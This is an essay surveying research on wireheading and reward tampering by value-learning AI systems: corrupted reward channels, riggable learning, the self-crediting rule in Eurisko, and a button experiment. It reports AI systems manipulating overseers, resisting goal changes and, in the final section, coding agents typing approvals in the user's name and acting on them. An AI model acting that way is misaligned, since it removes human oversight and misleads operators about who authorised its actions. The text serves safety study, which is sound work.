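$$\frac{P(\text{Friendly}\mid m)}{P(\text{unFriendly}\mid m)}=\frac{P(\text{Friendly})}{P(\text{unFriendly})}\times\frac{P(m\mid\text{Friendly})}{P(m\mid\text{unFriendly})}$$

The programmer types "X is Friendly" in 80% of the worlds where it is true and 1% of those where it is false, so the AI multiplies its starting odds of 9 to 1 by 80 to get 720 to 1. An operator who typed it a tenth as often in both kinds of world would be just as convincing. Yudkowsky points out that the strength of a message comes mainly from how unlikely the programmer would be to type it if the claim were false. He treats statements of fact the same way. An AI that thinks there is only a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries becomes 99.90% sure of it when a programmer types that it does.

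The same arithmetic applies when the learner causes the words itself, a case Yudkowsky did not work out. Suppose it types "X is Friendly" on the operator's keyboard. It would see those words in all 90,000 worlds where X is Friendly and in all 10,000 where it isn't, so the last fraction in the formula is 1 and its belief that X is Friendly stays at 90%.

Forgery also makes genuine messages less useful if the learner can't tell them from forged ones. If the learner's interference produces the words in a tenth of all worlds, whether or not X is true, reading them raises its belief in X to only 98.5%. If interference produces them in half of all worlds, its belief rises to only 94.1%. A learner whose goal is to be right about X therefore has a reason to keep forged messages out of the channel.

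A learner that treats the operator's words as evidence also has a reason to keep the channel open. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that has a 50% chance of choosing the right aim without asking its programmers and a 90% chance if it asks. It can tell that cutting itself off from them would be a mistake, even without knowing what they will answer. But this reason weakens as the learner becomes more confident. If it is already 99.9% sure, asking can improve its chances by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and a small inconvenience might outweigh that.

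All of this depends on the learner including its own actions in the calculation. If it multiplied its odds by 80 for a sentence it had typed itself, it would become 99.86% sure of something it had no new evidence for. One natural way of building a value learner makes this mistake. The calculation also leaves out a message's effect on other readers. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether its makers deploy it, even if the grades don't affect its reward.

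### Three ways to represent a goal

A learner can treat words as evidence about its goal only if it could be wrong about what that goal is. Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways an AI that can think about its own workings might represent its goal.

The learner's goal might be defined by the content of a stored concept. At the waterworks, the learner would then aim to produce whatever matches the entry for "good summary" in its memory. It could consider replacing that entry with "a blank page", and it would predict that handing in a blank page would then match the entry and meet the goal. This representation permits wireheading because the goal changes whenever the entry does.

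The learner might instead aim at a fixed description, such as "one page that lists every open fault". A blank page doesn't fit that description, whatever the memory entry says by then, so the learner has no reason to edit the entry. But it also has no reason to let the operator edit the entry. Yudkowsky describes an AI with three goals whose programmers want to remove one. The AI stops them because it expects all three of its current goals to be fulfilled if it does, and only two if it lets them go ahead. The learner at the end of the new manager's story reasons the same way.

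The learner might instead aim at something outside itself that the description only approximates. "One page that lists every open fault" is then its best current hypothesis about what the operator needs. If a summary has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the summary has an 81% chance of being what the operator needs. Editing the memory entry doesn't raise that chance, because it doesn't change what the operator needs, but hearing from the operator might well raise it. Yudkowsky concludes that a learner with this kind of goal would accept corrections without being subject to wireheading.

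He also warns that this structure is easy to fake. A designer could give a learner several goals, assign each a number, call the numbers probabilities, and have certain typed messages raise or lower them. Unless the designer is very careful, the learner's real goal will be whatever events adjust the numbers, and the motive to hijack the feedback will return. In one of his imagined dialogues, the AI decides that its true goal must be the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, and it proposes to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. When the programmer objects, it replies that the programmer will soon be satisfied with that plan too.

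### Value learners

In 2011 Daniel Dewey turned the general idea into a mathematical design called a value learner. A LessWrong post about his proposal, *Value learners and wireheading*, illustrates it with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. The drone starts out giving equal weight to two goals, flying to the home and flying to the office. For a small penalty, it could find out where the customer is. If it judged that option by its current, divided goals, it would see no benefit, because neither destination looks better than the other. Dewey's learner instead judges each possible future by the goals it would have in that future, so finding out is worthwhile because the drone will end up somewhere it knows to be right.

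Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes a rule of this kind as choosing the action a that maximises

$$\sum_{w}P(w\mid e,a)\sum_{u}P(C(u)\mid w)\,u(w)$$

Here w is a way the world might turn out, e is the evidence so far, and u is a candidate goal that gives each outcome a number. C(u) means that u is the correct goal. The probability of C(u) depends on w, so the learner scores each outcome by what it would believe about its goals if that outcome occurred.

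Armstrong shows what happens when designers get this detail wrong, with an agent that is evenly split on whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it judges the results by its present, divided goals, asking is worth

$$0.5\times(0.5\times1)+0.5\times(0.5\times3)=1$$

while causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask. If it follows the rule above, an outcome in which someone has told it to bake counts fully as a success for baking. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks.

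However, the correct rule also fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it infers from past experience that the answer would be "cake". Asking is now worth only 1, because the agent would then bake its single cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because its goals stay evenly split until somebody tells it the answer. So it doesn't ask, and it causes three deaths. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have given up some of what it values to have somebody confirm that cake was right.

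The trouble is that the agent expects its opinion to change in a particular direction but hasn't changed it yet. Armstrong proposes ruling this out with a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u))\quad\text{for every goal } u \text{ and action } a$$

An answer may change the learner's opinion a great deal, but the average of its possible later opinions, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is, has to equal its present opinion. Yudkowsky's AI meets this condition. The programmer might do one of three things, and X is Friendly in 72,000, 9 and 17,991 of the worlds where each happens, which add up to the 90,000 the AI started with. The AI therefore can't expect the programmer to talk it into anything. Under the same condition, an agent that already knows the answer will be "cake" would already have to value cake.

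*Value learners and wireheading* says that Dewey's design rules out wireheading in the traditional sense, because the rule for changing goals is part of the agent's calculation, not equipment it can tamper with. But the risk returns if people supply the changes, because the agent can affect those people. The post suggests testing a design by imagining that the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing the button would raise the agent's expected score, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only job is to mark handwritten 9s in pictures. The waterworks learner could easily fail this test. If it aims to do well by whatever goal the operator will have typed by Friday, it would benefit from using the button to make the operator want very little.

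### A rule against tampering that needs no list of tampering

A capable learner would probably find ways to tamper that aren't on a designer's list of forbidden actions. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, instead looked for a rule based only on the learner's own predictions.

In their model, the learner takes one action, which leads to a world state s. A person whose goal is u judges the state and gives it the true reward u(s). This reward passes through a function like Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which the action may have altered, and the learner receives only the output. At the terminal, s includes the summary and the condition of the score file.

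The learner keeps two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will record the reward r in state s, whatever the cause. C(u) is the probability that the person's goal is u, and from it the learner can work out C(r | s), the probability that an honest judge would give s the reward r. If nobody has interfered, B(r | s) and C(r | s) should agree. If the learner has rewritten its score file to read 10, B(10 | s) is nearly 1. But if it has no idea how good the summary is, and scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, C(10 | s) is only 1/11.

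Everitt and Hutter allow the learner to take only those actions for which

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward r and every state s that might result. They call such actions consistency preserving. The learner doesn't have to recognise an altered file as an altered file. It only has to notice that the reward it expects to record differs from what an honest judge's verdicts would look like.

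The effect on its motives takes one line of algebra. The learner's opinion of u after seeing reward r is C(u)C(r | s, u)/C(r | s). Averaging this over the rewards it expects gives

$$\sum_r \frac{B(r\mid s)}{C(r\mid s)}\,C(r\mid s,u)\,C(u)=C(u)$$

because B and C cancel and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. This is a version of Armstrong's condition. The value of a permitted action is then

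$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u)$$

in which the recorded reward no longer appears. Before it acts, the learner compares only states of the world, by its current opinion of what the person wants. It can still learn from the reward when it comes. Everitt and Hutter compare this to milk in a fridge: deciding to look inside shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is any, but seeing it should.

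Without the constraint, their value learner is no better than a reward maximiser. Its update formula treats every recorded reward as honest, and the value of each action exactly equals the expected recorded reward. They give the example of a chess program that assigns probability 2/3 to its makers wanting it to win and 1/3 to their wanting it to lose. It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 either way, or lose, which is worth −1 on the first theory and +1 on the second. The program loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. Since only makers who wanted a loss would reward one, its update makes it certain that its makers wanted it to lose, and it counts the game as a full success. A learner that treats praise it typed itself as genuine makes the same mistake. With the constraint, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program chooses the neutral position.

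The result rests on three assumptions:

1. B and C agree whenever the channel is intact.
2. At least one consistency-preserving action is available.
3. The channel stays intact unless the learner deliberately interferes with it.

The third may be the hardest to defend at a real terminal, where capture can be accidental. Typing slips are also a problem, because in this model a goal determines the honest score exactly. If an operator sometimes types 2 for 3, B and C would differ slightly almost everywhere, and strict equality could leave the learner with no permitted actions. Designers would have to include slips in C or accept approximate agreement. Everitt and Hutter list the effect of approximation among their open questions.

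They tested the design in a small simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four conditions of the reward channel: intact, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The reward maximiser always chose a state where the channel was stuck at 3. The constrained learner used two states where the experimenters knew the channel was intact to work out probabilities for ten possible goals. Under most settings, only actions that left the channel alone then passed its test.

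The simulation confirms that the algebra works when the learner can choose its state directly and the right goal is among its ten candidates. It doesn't show that a large neural network could keep two such sets of beliefs and compare them. The proof also covers only one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter call their results "a tentative starting point". They expect the method to extend to learners that infer goals from what people do or recommend. Those learners can also be misled by observations they have falsified. The constraint removes the incentive to wirehead but doesn't rule out accidents or interference by someone else.

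### Words or keystrokes

So far we have taken as given what the operator's words refer to. The learner has to learn this too, and what the operator types may be misleading evidence of it.

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI that is supposed to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To train it, one person places various objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button when they see a strawberry. The training examples come at the end of a causal chain in which a farm grows a strawberry, the first person puts it on the pedestal, and the second person sees it, decides what it is and presses the button. The designers mean to point at the strawberry, but the AI could take them to mean any link in this chain.

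In Cohen's argument about reward, faithful scoring supports the task hypothesis and the number hypothesis equally, but mistakes favor the number hypothesis. In the Arbital example, the second person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while the object on show is a scarf. A theory about strawberries can't explain that label. An AI that predicts button presses can explain it, and can also predict that banana peels in the control room will lead to more presses. A theory about a later link in the chain can account for everything that happened earlier, but not the other way round. So the most accurate theory of the labels will always be about whatever causes the button to go down.

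Suppose the operator has rated 200 summaries by typing "good" or "bad" at the terminal, and typed the wrong word three times, always while answering the telephone. Under the theory that "good" means a good summary, these can be treated as random slips at a rate of 1.5%. A theory about what makes the operator type "good" can include the telephone and predict all 200 words, so it fits the record nearly six million times better. To keep preferring the intended theory, a learner would have to start out considering the typing theory at least that many times less plausible. That corresponds to about 22 bits of extra complexity, which isn't much for a system that already has a detailed model of the operator.

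As with the altered score in Cohen's argument, experiments favour the wrong theory. The button goes down if a plastic strawberry fools the second person or if the AI presses it directly. The Arbital article suggests that the AI should describe the possible meanings and ask people which one they intended, instead of trying them out. That helps only if the AI understands the answer as a statement of what they intended, and not as more keystrokes to predict.

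Designers could also forbid the learner from using any theory that involves the operator's mind or hands. But a sufficiently complicated concept of a strawberry might bring the forbidden theory back indirectly, by including exactly those features of colour and texture that make a person think of strawberries. A convincing plastic strawberry would then qualify. The article still describes the problem as manageable for machine learning, perhaps by limiting how complicated the concept can become once the AI has learned it. It proposes a test in which simulated people make regular mistakes and the AI gains new ways of reaching the button partway through. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes the simplest version of the open problem, which is to build a program that can fool its own senses but still pursues its goal in the world.

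When the feedback consists of sentences, their ordinary meaning might help the learner detect tampering. Engineers could train a network to represent sentences and sensor readings in one shared code, using mostly text and readings that nobody has paired up. The network would represent a sentence about a leaking valve much like the readings from a leaking valve, because the two have patterns in common. If the learner then filled its text channel with "the summaries are excellent", its other readings would still correspond to something like "a program is writing to the operator's file", and it could detect the mismatch.

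This only partly solves the problem. Engineers would still need some paired examples to establish which sentences go with which situations, and the best way to predict the text in those pairs is again to model the keyboard. With enough data and computing power, the learner would discover the physical link between keyboard and text even from the unpaired training. It might still keep what a sentence describes separate from how the sentence arrived, but the training doesn't guarantee this. Today's language models are at least trained on a great deal of text before anyone scores them, so they don't have to learn what "good summary" means from 200 typed words.

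### Steering the answer

A learner that understands the operator's words perfectly, and never forges any, may still influence what it learns. Armstrong lists some ways a system that learns by asking questions could do this. It could choose whom to ask, wait until people are tired, ask leading questions, or use a word in a slightly different sense from theirs. It could invent hypothetical cases that draw out favourable answers and then generalise from those answers. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and feed itself the answers.

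*Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a LessWrong post, describes a program that runs an online forum and earns reward for admitting users to secret sections they have the right to enter. It checks this right by asking users to type a password, so it has a motive to tell them the password as it asks. The users do type the correct word, so inspecting the keystrokes would reveal nothing wrong. The post calls this a form of wireheading to which value learners are particularly vulnerable.

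To define the problem exactly, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, considered learners that pursue a goal while still finding out what it is. They describe a learning process as a rule that takes everything the learner has done and observed, its history h, and gives a probability to each candidate reward function R. The process is uninfluenceable if it has the form

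$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

where μ is a possible environment and P(R | μ) doesn't depend on anything the learner does. The learner's actions can affect how much it finds out about its environment, but not which goal belongs to which environment. A weaker requirement is that the process be unriggable, which means that the average reward function the learner expects to end up with is the same whatever it plans to do.

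Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and then adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

| What the child knows beforehand | Effect of choosing whom to ask | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not on which career | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | None on average, but it decides the career if they disagree | Influenceable but unriggable |
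| The mother will name banking and the father medicine | It decides the career | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and expects a reward of 10 instead of 1. If asking her also lowers the child's reward by 1 point, whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking her is now the worse choice for both a future banker and a future doctor. The child gives up reward by every standard it might adopt in order to control which one it adopts. The waterworks learner would have the same reason to send its questions at night if the day operator wanted every fault explained and the night operator were happy with one line.

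Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable learning avoids that particular loss, but it can go badly wrong in another way. They imagine a program that is about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its colour. Normally its goal will be for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals assigned to White and Black, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win. Either way, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be for White to win, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap its goal is always to lose, which is much easier than winning, so it makes the swap.

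Armstrong had found a similar gap in his own condition five years earlier. An agent that doesn't yet know which of two tasks is easy can expect to hear that the right one is "the hard one". Hearing this leaves its average opinion of each task unchanged but lowers its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would avoid hearing it. He therefore strengthened the condition so that it had to hold given any fact, though he wondered whether this would be too strong to be useful. The later paper offers a partial way round the gap. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average result, provided that designers consider a large enough set of environments. But processes with the same averages also lead to the same behaviour, so this doesn't stop the chess program from making the swap.

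Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid where money lay to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. They counted the mother's answer as the correct goal, and compared an ordinary learner with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. When both agents knew that she would say "banker", the ordinary learner walked over to hear it before collecting the money, and scored 9.5. The second agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9.

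When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary learner never asked. By not asking, it stayed evenly split between the two careers, so it could take the money and credit itself with 4.9. By the mother's standard it earned −0.1, while the other agent picked up the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When each parent was equally likely to name either career, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2, but by the mother's standard it averaged 2.45, against 5.0 for the other agent. These tiny worlds were designed to make the faults visible, and the agents knew in advance how the answers would affect their goals. Still, the ordinary learner only followed the rule of starting with an opinion and updating it on evidence. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an online introduction to the paper, singles out that rule as one an AI can manipulate.

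The better-performing agent used a goal that its own actions couldn't change. Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference with a note in an envelope. A learner that must follow what somebody wrote there an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it must follow what the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If it must follow what somebody would have written had they never switched it on, it can still write a note, but that note has no bearing on its goal. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a related safeguard, in which the AI judges outcomes at one time by the values people hold at a different time.

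Such goals are awkward for an operator who wants to keep correcting the learner. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", and an operator who types a new instruction every morning is modifying the process each time. To avoid this, designers would have to decide in advance how to count every possible message. They would also have to define "asking a parent" or "an operator answering" so that a plastic strawberry or a well-timed question couldn't meet the definition.

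## How can the channel be taken over by accident?

A system can gain control of its own score without predicting anything, unlike a learner that steers its questions, which has to predict the answers. Eurisko, Lenat's discovery program, is an early example of a system that did this.

Eurisko gave each of its rules a number called its worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a good discovery. In a 1983 paper that Yudkowsky quotes, Lenat describes one of the first rules the program wrote. The rule quickly reached a worth of 999, nearly the highest possible, and at first nobody could see why. Lenat's team watched it run and found that whenever Eurisko produced a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

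Eurisko tried out new rules and ranked them, and a rule that credited itself with other rules' work ranked high. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that the rule had any notion of worth. Yudkowsky describes Eurisko's search as slightly intelligent, more so than evolution but not enough to predict the effects of changing the program's own code.

Suppose the waterworks learner consisted of many small routines, and each score went to the routines the file listed as having helped with the summary. A routine that added its name to every summary with a score of 8 or more would soon look excellent. The operator's scores would be honest and correctly stored, but the learner could learn nothing from them about that routine.

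Lenat found this kind of bug hard to prevent, because the rules could change any of Eurisko's code, including the safeguards. He eventually protected a small part of the code from changes by the rules. Yudkowsky thinks this would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not in the long run. He suggests that the programmers tell the AI that changing its goal system is probably harmful, so that it avoids such changes until it can predict their effects in detail. Another bug in Eurisko was a new rule that recommended deleting every rule the machine had written. It fixed itself, because Eurisko deleted that rule among the first.

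### Corrupt states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give a model that covers accidents and deliberate tampering alike. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In the model, the world is always in some state s, and

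$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where Ṙ(s) is the true reward for being in that state, R̂(s) is the reward the learner observes, and C is a corruption function like the one in *REALab*. A state is corrupt if C does anything there but return the true reward unchanged. In the shower, C turns every reward into 1.

The model has no term for what the learner intends. A robot that wanders into the shower and a robot that rewires its sensor both end up in a state where the observed reward R̂ is 1 and the true reward Ṙ is low.

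Corruption is also harder to deal with than ordinary noise, because averaging doesn't remove it. If the operator sometimes types a score one point too high and equally often one point too low, the average of a hundred scores will be close to the truth. But if the program that writes the file turns every score for a two-column page into a 10, the average for those pages will be 10 however many scores are collected.

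A simple learner can easily get stuck in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues tested one on a small grid where a few goal tiles were worth 0.9 and one faulty tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The learner used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, it averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.0092. It had no concept of a sensor, so it could not have planned to interfere with one. Another agent explored the grid and then picked at random among the tiles whose observed reward met a cut-off. Its observed reward was about the same, but its true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the cut-off, and varied widely from run to run.

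### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that even a clever learner can't work out which of its rewards are false without some assumption about how the channel fails. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the learner gets than it would have got from the best policy chosen with full knowledge of how the world works. Worst-case regret is the largest regret the learner could have in any world it has to consider.

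Suppose that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then for any policy π, any starting state s₀ and any number of steps t,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,s_0,t)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\check\pi}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi,s_0,t)$$

where 𝓜 is the set of possible worlds. The right-hand side is half the worst-case regret of the worst policy there is, and no policy can guarantee anything better than that.

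The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If a state is truly worth 0.9 in one world, it is worth 0.1 in the other, and the mirror world's corruption function turns the rewards round again before the learner sees them. The learner therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world. Let B and W be the best and worst totals that any policy could earn in the original. The best total in the mirror world is then t − W, and the learner's two regrets add up to

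$$(B-G)+\big((t-W)-(t-G)\big)=B-W$$

At least one of them must be half of B − W or more. Applying this to the world where B − W is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the file at the waterworks shows an average score of 0.9 for long summaries and 0.2 for short ones. If the file is right, writing short summaries loses 0.7 a day. If every score in the file is reversed, long summaries are really worth 0.1 and short ones 0.8, so writing long ones loses 0.7 a day. A learner that knows only what is in the file can't tell which case it is in. Alternating between the two lengths would lose an average of 0.35 a day in either case, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller loss in both.

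Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because if any corruption is possible, observed rewards have no particular connection with true ones. The theorem mainly shows that designers must specify how the channel might fail before they can claim that a learner copes with such failures.

### Why evidence is not enough

Everitt and colleagues prove that a value learner can do badly even when only a few states are corrupt, although it isn't trying to maximize the observed reward itself. This is true even if the learner can reach any state, stay there, and find high true rewards in most states.

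Suppose the waterworks learner can choose among ten page layouts with recorded scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It knows that at most two of these scores are wrong. After trying all the layouts, it settles on the one with a recorded score of 1. But the two wrong scores might be the highest and the lowest, so that the layout it chose is truly worth 0.1 and the one that seemed worst is worth 1. The learner would then lose 0.9 a day for ever. If it distrusted the highest score and chose another layout, the same could be true of that one.

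This is a worst case, and it would rarely happen if corrupt states were placed at random. But their placement seems to be related to what learners prefer. In each of the paper's examples, the learner ends up in the corrupt state because the false reward there attracts it.

The problem arises because the learner finds out a layout's score only by using that layout. If a faulty program inflates the scores of two-column pages, the learner never sees an accurate score for one. Everitt and colleagues suggest decoupled feedback, which lets the learner hear about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should spend its time in the shower.

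They illustrate the difference with two states, each worth either 0 or 1, at most one of which is corrupt. Ordinarily, the learner gets a reward from each state only for that state. If it observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, then either both observations are right, state 1 is really worth 1, or state 2 is really worth 0. With decoupled feedback, the learner can get a report on both states from each state. If both reports give 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, they must be true, because they could both be false only if both states were corrupt.

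More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt and the learner can move between all states. It can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can get reports on each state from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the correct reports always outnumber the false ones. If one of the waterworks' terminals might be faulty, the operator could rate Monday's summary at three of them, and the learner could go by the majority.

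This approach escapes the no-free-lunch theorem only because corruption is limited. Without a limit, all the terminals could be wrong in the same way, and their agreement would not be evidence that they were right. The approach also handles faulty equipment better than faulty judgement. An operator who overrates flattering summaries will do so at every terminal, and the same problem arises when models are trained on ratings from users who like flattery. The idea later became a training method called decoupled approval.

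### The misread keystroke

Researchers have disagreed about whether these results apply to a learner that gets no rewards and instead infers what a person wants from their behaviour. Some held that such a learner is safe because it uses its observations only as evidence. Others thought it just as exposed as a reward maximiser. Everitt and colleagues answer with an example that has a supervisor, a learner and two states, which we can adapt to the terminal.

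The operator can read summaries in an old layout or a new one, and prefers the old. Each day the learner can show the old layout, show the new one, or leave the choice to the operator, who types O or N. While the old layout is on screen, the keys have no effect. While the new one is on screen, they affect the chance of going back to the old one, which depends on an unknown number p:

| Chance of going back to the old layout | Operator types O | Operator types N |
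|---|---|---|
| In general | 1 − p | 0.5 − p |
| If p = 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| If p = 0 | 100% | 50% |

In fact p is 0.5, and a fault makes the learner read O as N whenever the new layout is on screen. The operator keeps typing O, which the learner records as N, and the old layout comes back half the time.

The learner considers two explanations. In the first, the operator wants the old layout, a fault is changing the letters, and O works only half the time. In the second, the operator wants the new layout, there is no fault, and N works only half the time. Both predict exactly what the learner sees, so if it initially assigns a 10% probability to a fault, that probability will still be 10% after a thousand keystrokes. It can't learn anything while the old layout is on screen either, because what the operator types there has no effect and so doesn't indicate which layout they prefer. The learner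 therefore concludes that the operator probably wants the new layout, and shows it every day from then on.

The learner's goal is to give the operator the right layout, and it never tampers with anything. But its choice keeps it in the one state where it misinterprets the operator's feedback, and the operator's judgement no longer affects what it does.

When Everitt posted an early version of the example online, a commenter suspected that the problem arose because the learner had a move the supervisor lacked. The supervisor couldn't go from the sound state to the corrupt one, so it couldn't show which was better. The commenter asked what would happen if both had the same moves. Everitt replied that the learner doesn't need to be able to choose to enter the corrupt state, because it could get there by chance. He said the problem requires only that the learner can stay there and that the supervisor's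 actions in the sound state reveal nothing about the corrupt one.

Another commenter disliked having to assume a misperception and thought a better example would be a supervisor who doesn't act on their own preferences. The commenter said a programmer could easily mistakenly let a simple automatic system act in the supervisor's place in one state, and the learner would have no fundamental way to tell that system from the supervisor. Everitt answered that neural networks do misread inputs, and that the same mathematics could describe a person influenced by drugs or propaganda. He had chosen a sensory error because he was interested in learners that wirehead themselves rather than the human.

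The second commenter's version may be more likely at a terminal. A score box pre-filled with an 8 is a simple automatic system acting in the operator's place.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the example is much harder to construct than a corrupt state for a reward maximiser, so learners that infer preferences from actions may be less vulnerable. Several sources of evidence about each state would also help, unless a whole group of states were corrupt in ways that agreed with one another.

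### A button that training could not ignore

All these learners end up in a corrupt state because they rate it highest. Metoyer (2026) found in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that training can produce something like wireheading even when solving the task would have earned more of the reward the system was trained on.

The main task was a small computer game in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal quickly is worth nearly 1. To help the agent learn, Metoyer added a reward for satisfying three artificial needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need h starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The total drive at step t is

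$$D_t=h_1^2+h_2^2+h_3^2$$

and the agent's extra reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. Over a whole game these amounts add up to D₀ − D_T, the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Since D₀ is 0.75 and the drive can't be negative, the agent can't get more than 0.75 out of its needs, whatever it does.

Metoyer then gave some agents a button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start immediately earns the full 0.75, which is the most an agent can earn without reaching the goal. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the game, and on every one an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and then solving the task, with later rewards counted slightly less than earlier ones.

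PPO, a widely used training algorithm, didn't find this solution. Across four settings, agents with the button learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 without it. In a second game the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. One setting of the first game shows what made the difference:

| Rewards and button | Runs that learned the task, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
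| Task and needs, no button | 20 |
| Task and needs, free button | 1 |
| Button costs 0.01 per press | 3 |
| Button costs 0.1 per press | 20 |
| Button costs 1 per press | 20 |

The extra reward helped the agent a lot until it could satisfy its needs by itself. After that, the agent did worse with the reward than without it. A small penalty for using the button fixed the problem, although Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 runs would succeed with a penalty of 0.1. This was one of 9 hypotheses that failed, out of the 23 that Metoyer wrote down before running the experiments.

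These agents' choices remained close to random, so it would be wrong to say that they learned to seek out the button. With seven possible actions, an agent choosing at random would press the button on about 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% and 10% of steps in two of the four settings, and on 19% and 27% in the other two. They picked up the key in most games but opened the door in only about one in six, though an agent seeking reward would have gone through it. Their total reward was around 0.7, less than half of what was available.

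Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that has learned nothing can keep the needs low and collect almost the whole 0.75 by pressing at random. Each press brings a small reward immediately, while an agent that acts at random rarely reaches the goal, so the frequent small rewards may obscure the rare large one. The training logs fit this account. Nearly all the agents with the button reached the goal by chance early on, but of the 77 that did so and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first.

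Something similar happened without a button when the needs grew quickly. Many agents in the first game kept dropping the key and picking it up again until time ran out. Each pick-up satisfied one need, but the other two rose almost to their maximum, and the agents lost more reward than they gained.

The experiments cover two small games and essentially one version of one algorithm. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which may matter a lot for agents that stayed near random. The comparison with the best possible play also assumes a player who sees the whole board, while the agents saw only a small square of it. Still, the experiments show that removing the incentive to take over a reward channel doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will leave the channel alone.

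### Messages the user never typed

A language model can take over a typed channel more directly, by writing the operator's next message itself. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) reports two cases involving Anthropic's coding agent. In one, Dwyer asked the agent to preview a draft article and list the five worst typos. The agent found five real errors, then wrote that they were all intentional and added "Please deploy." It took this as Dwyer's instruction and published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked what had happened, the agent said that Dwyer had written the message.

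The other case did less harm. The agent had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and adding that he would look up the rest by hand.

In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) collected cases from other users. In one, the agent told itself to shut down a rented AI server and then attributed the order to the user. In another, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval.

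*Edward James Young's Shortform* describes the same behaviour in Claude Code running on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The agent was working alone, checking on long training runs at intervals. Between checks it would sometimes write itself a message labelled as coming from a human, and act on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the runs, which it followed. A commenter posted a log in which the agent asked whether to save some work, then answered yes itself and added a new default setting for future work. The user interrupted to say they hadn't typed that. This time the agent agreed and said it would ignore the message.

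These cases are real enough to take seriously, but they are poorly documented. The evidence is screenshots, logs and users' recollections, with no count of how often the behaviour occurs and no explanation from Anthropic. Dwyer points out that people may notice the behaviour only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad, so the reported cases could make it look more self-serving than it is.

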